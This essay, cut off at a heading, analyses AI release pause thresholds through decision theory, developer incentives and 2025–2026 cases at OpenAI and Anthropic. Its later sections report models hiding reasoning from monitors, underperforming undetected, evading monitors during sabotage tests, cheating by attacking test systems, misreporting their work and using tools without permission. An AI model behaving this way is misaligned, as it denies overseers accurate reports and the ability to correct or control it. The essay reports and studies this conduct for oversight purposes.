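In the worked example, when 10% of models are dangerous, decisions based on the original test do as much harm, on average, as 0.82 false alarms per model. The sharper test reduces this to 0.32, so using it prevents about as much harm as half a false alarm per model. If a false alarm delays a release by six months and each month of delay does the same harm, the decision-maker should be willing to delay every model by almost three months to get the sharper result.

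Pausing a release for a study is worthwhile only if the findings might change the decision about whether to keep pausing, and if they arrive before newer models make them outdated.

Montazerhodjat and Lo faced the same trade-off in choosing the size of a drug trial. A larger trial gives a more reliable answer but keeps an effective drug from patients for longer. They assumed that the delay from each additional patient per group does 0.004% as much harm as rejecting an effective drug. The best trial for prostate cancer then has 2,414 patients in each group, more than twice as many as the best trial for pancreatic cancer. When waiting does more harm, it is better to settle for less information, so an AI developer should spend less time on extra tests if the model would bring large, urgent benefits.

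A short pause is most attractive when a release would be irreversible, because the decision-maker can end the pause at any time. A developer that runs the model on its own servers keeps some control after release. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes how it could block particular users, limit how often people use the model, remove features, forbid certain uses or shut the model down. These options make a miss less harmful, provided the developer notices the problem before most of the harm occurs. The developer loses most of these options if it publishes the model's weights, which supports the stricter threshold that Raman and colleagues suggest for such models.

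### When false alarms cause misses

The calculations above treat each decision separately. But people who have experienced many false alarms may ignore a real one, so each false alarm does more harm than it appears to.

Tornado warnings provide some of the best evidence, because forecasters issue many of them and usually learn afterwards whether they were right. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes in parts of the United States where different shares of warnings were false alarms. Where that share was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries were 14% to 32% higher. The comparison is observational, so other differences between the areas may explain part of the increase.

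Surveys of residents raise doubts about the explanation. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), which surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern states, reports that about 75% of American tornado warnings are false alarms. The actual share of false alarms in a person's county did not predict whether that person took shelter. Residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were, and people who believed false alarms were more common were more likely to protect themselves. But the surveys relied on people's reports of their own behaviour, whereas Simmons and Sutter counted casualties. False alarms plausibly cause deaths, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

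In 2012, after calls to reduce false alarms, American forecasters began to require more evidence before issuing a tornado warning. Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, used signal detection theory to separate this change from changes in the forecasters' skill. Skill stayed about the same, so the stricter standard led to fewer false alarms but more missed tornadoes. The share of tornadoes with a warning before they formed fell from 70% in 2011 to 50% in 2016.

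Brooks and Correia knew of no research estimating how bad each error is, but the cut-off formula gives a rough estimate of the relative weights implied by the forecasters' choices. The formula requires the share of threatening storms that produce a tornado. Brooks and Correia set this at 10%, a figure they call arbitrary. On that assumption, the forecasters acted as if missing a tornado was 7 to 9 times as bad as a false alarm in 2011, and 4 to 5 times as bad in 2016, though they may never have discussed such a ratio. An outsider could do the same calculation for an AI developer's cut-off score, given estimates of how common dangerous models are and how well the test separates them from safe ones.

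O'Brien and colleagues warn of a similar problem for AI companies that monitor released models. If a company sets its alert thresholds too low, staff may develop "alert fatigue" and start treating each new alert as a false alarm. If the monitoring system restricts or withdraws models automatically, low thresholds can also lead to needless withdrawals, which harm the company and its users.

The decision-maker can include alert fatigue in F. Suppose each false alarm made staff 0.1 percentage points more likely to ignore a later alarm about a dangerous model. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, this would add 0.001 × 99, or about 0.1, to an F of 1, and the break-even probability would rise from 1% to 1.1%. If the effect were ten times stronger, it would rise to about 2%. Alert fatigue is therefore a reason to raise a threshold somewhat, but it would have to be very strong to justify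 ignoring a serious chance of disaster.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest varying the response, with alerts that range from gentle to "code red". The threshold would be low for mild measures, such as filtering a model's outputs, and high for a shutdown. Each step has its own break-even probability. Suppose a false alarm still does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 99, and that filtering does 0.05 units of harm if the model is safe and prevents 60 of the 99 units if it is dangerous.

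| Chance of danger | Cheapest response |
|---|---|
| Below 0.08% | Release without filtering |
| 0.08% to 2.4% | Release with filtering |
| Above 2.4% | Full pause |

If the decision-maker cannot filter, they should pause when the probability of harm reaches 1%. If they can, they should start filtering at 0.08% and pause only at 2.4%, because filtering prevents most of the harm and is a twentieth as burdensome as a needless pause.

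## Why would a developer and the public place the line differently?

The 1% break-even probability in the earlier example applies to a decision-maker who counts everyone's gains and losses. A company mostly counts its own, and it receives only part of a model's benefits and bears only part of the harm. It may therefore choose a different cut-off score even if it agrees with the public about how likely the model is to be dangerous.

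A developer may take the danger as seriously as the public does. In the prospectus it filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, adds that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

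### Who pays for each mistake

| | A needless pause | A dangerous release |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer and its investors** | Lost sales and lost ground to rivals | Lawsuits, repairs and lost customers; at worst, the whole company |
| **Users** | A longer wait for a better model | Harm to some of them, and the loss of the model if the developer withdraws it |
| **Defenders, such as security teams** | A longer wait for help in finding weaknesses | More attacks to deal with |
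| **Third parties** | Little at first, though benefits such as new medicines may arrive later | Most of a catastrophe |
| **Rivals** | New customers | A share of any backlash against the industry |

When a developer pauses a release, some of what it loses goes to its rivals. If a customer moves to a competitor's model that is nearly as good, the developer loses the whole sale, while society loses only the small difference in quality. A pause can therefore harm the developer much more than the public.

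Let g be the developer's share of the total loss from a false alarm, and s its share of the total loss from a miss. A false alarm then costs the developer g × F and a miss costs it s × M, so its cost ratio is

(s × M)/(g × F) = (s/g) × (M/F).

The developer is less cautious than the public only when its share of the harm, s, is smaller than its share of the benefit, g. A company that bears 5% of the harm and captures 5% of the benefit would choose the same cut-off as the public, even though other people suffer 95% of the harm. If it instead bears 1% of the harm and captures 25% of the benefit, the ratio falls from 99 for the public to 99 × 0.01/0.25, or about 4, for the developer, and the break-even probability rises from 1% to 20%.

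There is good evidence that innovators usually capture little of the benefit. William Nordhaus (2004) estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* that they kept about 2.2% of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to consumers. If g were 2.2% for an AI developer that bore 5% of the harm, its cost ratio would be 225, and it would hold back models that the public would want released.

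Recent prices suggest that AI developers also pass on much of the benefit. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that the price of processing text with AI has fallen 97% since the end of 2024, and that OpenAI cut its prices fivefold in July 2026. But Nordhaus measured the value of innovations over decades, whereas a pause lasts for weeks or months. Over that period, most of what a developer loses may be sales that go to rivals. If a pause costs society $200 million and the developer $150 million, g is 75%. It could exceed 100%, because a sale that moves to a competitor is a full loss to the developer but hardly any loss to society.

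### Harm that a company can't pay for

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that when a firm could cause more harm than its assets can cover, it takes too little care and may do too much of the dangerous activity. The firm ignores the harm beyond its assets because it can't lose more than it owns.

Anthropic could pay for quite large accidents, but not for a pandemic that killed a million people. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. That is more than six times the $19.8 billion miss in the earlier example. If an attack caused such a pandemic, and each death counted as a loss of $10 million, the harm would come to $10 trillion, and Anthropic's cash and short-term investments would cover 1.3% of it. Its shareholders could also lose the value of the company, which The New Republic's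 *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports at an estimated $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, or at most a fifth of the harm.

If the attack killed ten million people instead, the public's loss would be ten times larger, but the developer's would be the same. The developer's cost ratio therefore stops rising just where the public's becomes very large, so the two are likely to disagree most about the worst dangers. Victims would also have to prove that a particular model helped the attackers. If they could do so in only one case in ten, the developer's expected payment would fall by another factor of ten.

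Insurance could make up some of the difference, because an insurer would charge careless developers more. But Anthropic warns in its prospectus that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may be able to cover a catastrophic incident, as Nolan reports. Shareholders have even less reason to worry about human extinction. Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically in that case, as thezvi points out, so their prices can't reflect the danger. The company's executives do have a non-financial reason for caution, because their own lives are at stake.

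Lawsuits are not the only way smaller accidents hurt developers. Anthropic tells investors that it may discover a model's dangerous abilities only after release, and might then have to withdraw or retrain the model "at significant expense", according to The New Republic. It also tells them that a serious incident at any leading developer could hurt Anthropic by bringing public backlash and sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. This shared risk makes missing a dangerous ability more damaging for the whole industry, but it weakens each company's reason to be careful, since a developer that avoids its own accidents may still suffer from a rival's.

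### One test, two cut-offs

To see how much these shares matter, take the earlier test, in which one model in ten is dangerous and the average scores of safe and dangerous models are 1.5 standard deviations apart. The public has a cost ratio of 99 and the developer a ratio of 4. For the developer, b is 9 × 1/4, or 2.25, and its best cut-off is

0.75 + ln(2.25)/1.5 ≈ 1.29.

| | Public's choice | Developer's choice |
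|---|---|---|
| **Break-even probability** | 1% | 20% |
| **Cut-off score** | −0.85 | 1.29 |
| **Safe models held back** | 80% | 10% |
| **Dangerous models released** | 0.9% | 42% |
| **Total loss to everyone, per 1,000 models** | 815 | About 4,200 |

The loss in the last row counts a false alarm as 1 and a miss as 99, as before. Pausing every model without testing would give a loss of only 900, so in this example the public would be better off with a total ban than with a developer that tests every model carefully and then follows its own interests.

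Both parties read the test correctly, but they disagree about every model that scores between −0.85 and 1.29, which is about 67% of them. Out of 1,000 models, 633 safe ones and 41 dangerous ones fall in this range. The developer can truthfully say that the public wants to stop about 15 safe models for every dangerous one, and the public can reply that each dangerous model does as much harm as 99 needless pauses.

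A better test would reduce the disagreement between the developer and the public even if their interests stayed the same. If the averages were 3 standard deviations apart, the developer's cut-off would be 1.77 and the public's 0.70, and they would disagree about only 19% of models. Most models would then score so low or so high that both would make the same choice.

### What a pause costs the developer

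The developer's ratio of 4 is invented, and no company has published the figures needed to replace it. Anthropic's prospectus gives some idea of what the company would lose by pausing. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings show what a company thinks could happen but are weak evidence of how likely it is.

Anthropic's revenue depends heavily on new models. The company calls a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases inherent to staying at the frontier (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). More than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak. If the same share applied to its third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, new models would bring in about $4.5 billion a month.

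A month's delay would cost much less than that at first, because most customers would keep using the previous model. Losing one sale in twenty would cost about $220 million, close to the $200 million in the earlier example. But some of the lost customers might never return. Selling less also wouldn't save Anthropic much, because it has committed to paying at least $417 billion for chips and servers, whatever happens to its business.

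In the third quarter of 2026, thezvi thinks, Anthropic struggled against OpenAI because users disliked several of Anthropic's models and a rival's model was impressive. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed sharply, from 145% to 45%, but 45% is still fast, so falling behind temporarily doesn't seem to be fatal to a company in its position. A quarter with weaker models is only a rough substitute for a pause, and other things may also have slowed growth.

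So far, safeguards have cost less than pauses. Anthropic found the cost of its ASL-3 protections reasonable. Wang and Soni report that safety work took up about 6% of the company's research computing in a sample week in July, though the company calls the work "resource-intensive" and its returns unclear. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* says that the company also put off training a powerful new model over security concerns.

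Selling shares may make it harder for a developer to delay a release for longer. David Hsu, who studies technology companies at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic is asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability could outpace safety (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Anthropic answers that the market will reward reliable and secure systems. If so, caution is partly in the company's own interest, but mainly when it prevents failures that customers notice. A business customer has little reason to pay extra for a model that is less useful to terrorists.

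### If a rival would release anyway

A developer might also choose a lenient cut-off for unselfish reasons. Suppose it cares about everyone equally and keeps the public's cost ratio of 99. A rival is about to release a similar model with similar weaknesses, and 90% of the harm would happen even if the developer paused. Pausing would prevent only the remaining 10%, so the developer's ratio falls to 9.9. Its break-even probability rises from 1% to about 9%, and its best cut-off on the original test moves from −0.85 to 0.69. It would release 21% of dangerous models instead of 0.9%.

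The assumed 90% isn't absurd. Yeni Şafak cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by about four months. Suppose a dangerous model would do steady harm for three years, and a downloadable model with the same ability and no safeguards would appear four months later. Holding back the first model would prevent 4 of 36 months of harm, or 11%. The share would be much larger if the developer were further ahead, or if defenders used the four months to fix the weaknesses that attackers would exploit.

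People often forget that the same argument applies to the benefits. If the rival's model would provide 90% of the harm, it may also provide 90% of the benefit to users. Both F and M then fall to a tenth of what they were, so the ratio is 99 again. A public-spirited developer needs another reason to think that pausing would do a lot of harm, such as the belief that the world would be worse off if the developer lost its lead.

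Even when each developer reasons correctly, the joint result can be bad. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, a company loses 1 unit each time it pauses needlessly, and the models share a flaw that has a 5% chance of being dangerous. If the flaw is dangerous and only one company pauses, 90% of the harm still happens.

- One company's release adds an expected 0.05 × 9.9, or about 0.5 units of harm. Its pause would have an expected cost of 0.95 units, so it releases, and so does the other.
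- Together the releases have an expected harm of 0.05 × 99, or about 5 units. A joint pause would have cost 0.95 × 2, or 1.9 units.

Both companies should want an agreement to pause, but neither should want to pause without one. Economists call this a collective-action problem. The problem is worse for a selfish developer, because it also loses customers to its rival.

### Anthropic's argument and its critics

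In February 2026, Anthropic used this reasoning when it dropped its promise to pause. It argued that a careful developer that stops alone would lose its lead, and with it the ability to do safety research and serve the public. It added that one company might be unable to achieve some of the protections in its old policy. RAND, for example, considers the highest of its five security levels "currently not possible" and expects developers would need help from national security agencies to reach it.

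The company has kept to this position. In September 2026 Amodei called for the whole industry to pace its progress, but thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that it will not slow down on its own. The only step it will take alone is to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic also warns in the prospectus that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with less constrained competitors, according to Yeni Şafak.

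Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and works for Anthropic, has defended it in more detail. He doubts that this is a standard collective-action problem, in which every company wishes the others would stop too. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. A company that stopped alone would look alarmist in the current political climate, and its competitors would find it easier to raise money and hire staff. He also thinks a company near the front of the race can argue more credibly for slowing down than one that has dropped out. He doesn't rule out a unilateral pause in future, but says he can't describe the circumstances that would justify one well enough to promise it.

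Karnofsky also argues that such policies were always going to change. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) had compared companies' commitments to an early version of a product, which a company releases and then improves as it finds faults. Critics accept that details would change, but they object that the pause was the policy's central idea and that some people trusted Anthropic or chose their careers because of it. A promise gives the public little protection if the company can withdraw it whenever it becomes hard to keep, because that is when the public needs it.

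The old promise did contain an exception. GovAI points out that a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its protections if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. The pause was therefore conditional from early on, but Anthropic let many people believe otherwise. GovAI lists three things the company could have done:

- Keep the promise and pause, and so fall behind.
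- Keep the promise and use the exception, which would have tempted it to claim that its model added little risk even when this was false.
- Drop the promise and explain why.

GovAI prefers the last. It had already thought an actual pause unlikely, so it believes the public lost less than it seemed to.

Other critics reject the assumption that Anthropic is the careful company. They judge care by what a company does, so a developer that matches its most reckless rival is no longer careful, whatever its intentions. This is a good reply to the claim that Anthropic's lead is valuable in itself. It is weaker against a company that would use its lead differently from its rivals, for example by spending more on safeguards or publishing more about its risks. Outsiders can check some of this, which is a better test of the argument than the company's account of its motives.

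Critics also dispute that Anthropic has to accept the political situation as it is. A pause by a leading company might be credible because it would be expensive. GovAI agrees that it would have been a credible signal and could have prompted collective action, and expects a much weaker reaction to a published report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies release. Karnofsky expects the opposite, and nobody has tested either prediction with a long pause at a leading developer. Whichever prediction is right, if only common rules can solve the problem, as the competition argument holds, Anthropic should be pressing hard for them. GovAI finds that it is doing less than that argument requires.

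### A reason not to report a crossing

Anthropic also argues that if crossing a threshold would force the company to stop for months, the people who decide whether a model has crossed it have a strong reason to conclude that it hasn't. GovAI says this gave Anthropic an incentive under its old policy not to declare its higher thresholds crossed, which could have misled the public about the risk. Karnofsky says he would not have been keen to write honest risk reports under such conditions.

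Developers are most tempted to release a model when the evidence about its safety is unclear. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports, citing the prospectus, that Anthropic regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release. Without lying, staff can favour release by asking for one more study before agreeing to pause, questioning a worrying test, or reading an ambiguous word such as "significant" in the more convenient way.

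A strict rule can protect people less than a mild one. Suppose, for example, that 100 models cross a threshold and all would do the same harm.

| Response to a declared crossing | Harm prevented in each declared case | Crossings the company declares | Total harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pause | 100% | 30 | 30% |
| Stronger safeguards | 50% | 90 | 45% |

The full pause would do better if the company declared more than 45 of the crossings. How often real companies would declare them is unknown, because outsiders can't tell a model that crossed the line undeclared from one that never reached it.

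The available evidence is consistent with Anthropic's claim but doesn't establish it. The company adopted its ASL-3 safeguards without being sure that it needed them, but they were feasible for it to adopt. A harder case came in February 2026, when it placed Claude Opus 4.6 below its threshold for automating entry-level research despite growing doubts. Later that month, its new policy removed the threshold. GovAI notes that crossing it would have required Anthropic to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The timing looks convenient, though Karnofsky says he had been working towards the new policy for a year.

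Anthropic's admission that its own rules tempted it to understate danger deserves some belief because it is embarrassing, but it also supported a change that the company wanted. The admission shows that the people who judge the evidence shouldn't also bear the consequences of the judgement. A company could respond by weakening those consequences or by giving the judgement to someone else, so the argument doesn't justify Anthropic's change on its own. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) recommends giving the judgement to someone else, and observes that regulators of food and medicines don't let manufacturers be the only judges of their own products.

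Even with weaker consequences, a company has some incentive to report a low risk, because it may face lawsuits, angry customers and new regulation if it reports a high risk and releases the model anyway.

### What the public wants

The cost ratios of 99 for the public and 4 for the developer are both made up. Surveys can't measure the public's real ratio, but they show which way most people lean. Gallup's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports that, when asked to choose in 2025, 80% of Americans preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if this slowed development, while 9% preferred developing AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules.

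AI experts are more hopeful about AI than the public, though many also want regulation. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (Pew Research Center, 2025) found that 51% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, compared with 15% of experts. Yet 58% of the public and 56% of experts worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much, so optimism about the technology evidently doesn't make people trust developers to set the limits alone.

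These answers are weak evidence about any particular pause. Gallup asked about data security as well as safety, and didn't say how long the delay would last or what people would have to give up. People who answered "concerned" could have been thinking of jobs, fraud or schoolwork as easily as pandemics. Both organisations asked their questions before the incidents and pauses of 2026, which may have changed many people's minds in either direction.

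Members of the public would also place the line differently from one another. A patient waiting for a treatment that a new model might help find could count a delay as ten times worse than the average person does, which gives a cost ratio of 9.9 and a break-even probability of about 9%. Someone who never uses AI and lives in a crowded city might have a ratio far above 99. Averaging the two ratios gives a single number for the calculation but doesn't settle whose losses should count for more.

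Attitudes differ even more between countries. In *How People Around the World View AI*, also from 2025, Pew reported that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI, but only 16% of South Koreans were. A developer usually releases a model in both countries at about the same time, and an engineered virus would reach both, even if only one had been willing to take the risk.

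## What happened when models reached the lines?

Between May 2025 and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic made five public decisions that show how pause thresholds work in practice. In the first two, a company thought a model might have crossed a biological threshold and released it with extra safeguards. In the other three, a company stopped some of its work, but a published capability threshold contributed to only one stoppage. The other stoppages followed a containment failure, bad behaviour in tests, and Anthropic's decision to raise its own standard.

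### Two releases under suspicion

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with its ASL-3 protections in place. Its policy required them for any model that crossed its threshold for biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic hadn't established that Opus 4 had crossed it, but said that it couldn't clearly rule this out, as it had for every earlier model, and that it would apply the protections while it studied the question further. It released a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, on the same day without those protections.

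Anthropic announced no delay, because its safeguards were ready when it wanted to release the model. It had also just slightly weakened its ASL-3 security standard, and outsiders can't tell whether the older standard would have delayed the release.

OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse websites and carry out tasks on its own virtual computer. OpenAI treated it as High in biology and chemistry, under a threshold published in April, and called the rating a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had set out in June how it would strengthen safeguards, expand testing and add security controls as its models approached High. This preparation probably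 explains why it could announce the rating and release the product on the same day.

Each company's leadership made the decision. At Anthropic, that meant the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy. The visible downsides were small in both cases.

Either release may still have come later than it would have without a threshold. A company that expects to need safeguards can choose a launch date that leaves time for them, and outsiders never see the earlier date it gave up. The two cases therefore show that a threshold can make a company prepare, but they can't show how long the preparation took.

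### Four weeks with Astra

GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach a level at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, after several days of tests and expert assessments. By then the company had already stopped some of Astra's training for a different reason:

- **July and August:** After a security incident that did not involve Astra, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The pause covered some of Astra's training.
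- **7 August:** OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Work that met them could continue.
- **18 August:** Much of the work on Astra was still on hold, as was the company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning.
- **28 August:** OpenAI restarted a large run for future versions of Astra, but continued to hold back some smaller experiments.
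- **1 September:** OpenAI rated Astra Critical and declared its safeguards good enough for release.
- **3 September:** OpenAI began to release the model.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to the threshold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the incident and the test results as reasons for slowing down. The incident alone would have stopped some training, and the company had already learned from it that its research systems needed better isolation. The threshold most clearly affected Astra, because OpenAI applied its strictest security to the model once it suspected a Critical capability. OpenAI also began monitoring every use of Astra with tools, which it had previously required only for training and evaluation.

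The 1 September rating was based on tests and expert assessments. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a newer version from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. While solving the newer version, Astra found and used two unreported flaws. In the expert assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

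OpenAI's threshold refers to "many" hardened critical systems, and these published examples cover only a few. The company could arguably have concluded that Astra was still below Critical, but it rated the model Critical anyway. This is mild evidence against the worry that developers will always interpret ambiguous results in a way that permits release. The evidence would be stronger if the rating had harmed OpenAI's interests, but by then the company believed its safeguards were ready, so the rating no longer prevented a release.

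### Did OpenAI wait for a standard?

The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt until it had specified a Critical standard for its safeguards, but in August OpenAI stopped only the work that failed its new security requirements. It continued the rest, including the parts of Astra's training and evaluation that already met those requirements.

OpenAI's duty to halt seems to have begun by 7 August, when the company said it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. A year earlier, with ChatGPT agent, it had treated that kind of doubt as enough to count a threshold as crossed, and it would be odd to apply a more lenient rule to a more dangerous level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) also reports that the framework required the August slowdown, which implies that the duty was already in force. OpenAI could argue that the duty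 began only when it rated the model Critical on 1 September, in which case the required halt began and ended that day.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a Critical standard before it resumed the work. In August it listed protections, such as isolated test environments and encrypted model weights, without saying how well they had to work. It came closest to setting a standard on 1 September, four days after the large run restarted and two days before the release. It wrote that its safeguards must "robustly prevent" attackers from using Astra to break into hardened systems, and must rapidly detect and contain harmful actions the model takes on its own. OpenAI didn't define "robustly" or "rapidly", and it judged the safeguards by whether they "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a phrase it also uses for High models.

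OpenAI may still have followed its rule. The framework requires it to specify a standard but not to publish it, and OpenAI says it restarted the large run only after new safety and security requirements were in place. It complied if those requirements amounted to a Critical standard, but people outside the company can't check whether they did. This is a serious weakness in the threshold that comes closest to an outright stop.

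### What the safeguards could show

OpenAI released better evidence about Astra's safeguards than about the standard they had to meet. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% would have to get past separate filters. OpenAI also built a test from the hardest tasks in an earlier cyber evaluation, in which a model could cheat by attacking the systems around the test. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of attempts and Astra never did.

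However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, which matters because OpenAI relies on monitoring as a second layer of defence in case a model misbehaves. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told it to underperform on purpose, it could do so undetected, and when they asked it to carry out sabotage, it sometimes evaded the company's monitors.

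The company released Astra anyway, arguing that the model broke safety rules less often than Sol and that the evasion occurred mainly when testers asked for it. This reasoning is plausible for a model that is inclined to behave well. But it relies more on the model's behaviour in tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Hidden underperformance was probably not a problem for the cyber rating, since Astra scored very high. It is a bigger problem for any later model that scores just below a threshold.

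OpenAI's leadership was responsible for the decisions, and a White House official told Axios that the company had informed the government of the delay voluntarily. OpenAI says that its security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it hasn't quantified this. There is no planned release date to compare with the actual one, so the delay may have been longer or shorter than the 27 days between the first warning and the release.

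After Astra's release, OpenAI at first gave only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced cyber features, and planned to admit more defenders later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that the company acknowledged the limits would prevent some legitimate work on fixing weaknesses. The monitors could also interrupt long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. This graded response let OpenAI release and sell the model sooner, but it shifted part of the burden to the security teams that had to wait for access.

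### When behaviour was the problem

In September, OpenAI halted training and evaluation for 11 days after a containment failure. The closest rule it had published was much narrower. Under the monitoring system it described in August, a likely breach of a critical security boundary triggers a top-priority alert, and OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that nothing is wrong.

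Unlike most pause thresholds, this rule limits how long people may deliberate and requires them to stop if they are still unsure when the time runs out. But it applies to only one activity. When OpenAI halted a large part of its research in September, it had no public rule for a stop on that scale or for when to start again, so outsiders had no fixed standard for judging the restart.

In the same weeks, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it says was not covered by the training pause. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained why in a Wall Street Journal interview that thezvi quotes. The model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to continue tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

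No capability threshold would have caught either fault. OpenAI had begun to run alignment tests that could block a model from internal use, so it was prepared to act on a result of this kind. But Jain described a comparison with the previous model, not a fixed score. A rule that each model must behave at least as well as the last is easy to apply, because nobody has to agree on how much deception is tolerable. However, the same bad behavior can do more damage in a more capable model, and the rule, used alone, would still allow that model's release. It would also block a safe model that behaved slightly worse than an excellent predecessor.

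OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the cancellation as part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. He is probably right, which limits what we can learn from the case. A model that misreports its own work is a poor product, so cancelling it was in the interest of both the company and the public. A model that customers liked and that endangered mainly other people would be a harder test.

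GPT-6.1 Astra's pause has no end date because OpenAI doesn't plan to release that version. The company hopes to train later models from the same base, which would recover some of the money it spent. Business Standard reports that OpenAI said its September training pause set it back against competitors, but didn't say by how much. In thezvi's view, the cancelled release left Anthropic in a strong position, since its latest model was already ahead at the high end. He suggested that Anthropic was well enough placed to hold back its own next large model in return.

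OpenAI has since proposed that its research lead, head of safety and chief scientist should approve major training runs, and that staff should set out in advance how a run might go wrong. Thezvi would add the board and members of the technical staff, so that the people with a veto don't all come from one level of management. More vetoes would reduce the chance of approving a dangerous model but raise the chance of stopping a safe one. They would also make it harder for one executive under commercial pressure to get a model approved without enough scrutiny.

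### A delay without an incident

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. The company had decided to "require a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had caused the delay.

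The trigger was therefore a safeguard threshold, which Anthropic raised shortly before acting. The company didn't publish the level its security and alignment must reach, and will decide in January whether they have reached it. If they haven't, it says it will extend the delay.

A month earlier, Anthropic had disclosed what appears to be the same delay. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the company's October prospectus mentioned a postponement of more than a month, intended to protect the model's weights and other secrets from theft. The November essay added alignment as a second reason. The alignment reason is better evidence of restraint, because even a company that cared little about public safety would have a commercial interest in protecting its secrets.

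The company is using the time to work on safety and security. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders of technical teams. It has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Before using major changes to its algorithms in training, it also plans to check whether they would make models harder to monitor.

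At about the same time, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed full internal use of one, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. The company still had other models on offer. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* says it had released updated versions of two leading models, Fable and Mythos, on 9 November, and describes the hold as applying to some newer models until filters against misuse improve.

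As a second measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using that model in research to make future models more capable. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves with little human guidance. Research on alignment, security and safety is exempt.

This is the only stoppage here whose length the company fixed in advance, and it doesn't take a test result to trigger it. Even if training took no time, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 rounds a year in which each new model helps build the next. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei would like the law to require would allow four to six. A 14-day wait matters little while each generation takes months, since it adds at most 12% to a 120-day cycle. If AI ever cut the cycle to two weeks, the same wait would double it.

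Under the rule, Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier and which research is about safety. Safety research is hard to separate from other research, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it more useful. Anthropic calls the period an experiment, and Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei presents it as a small first step.

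### Could anyone check the delay?

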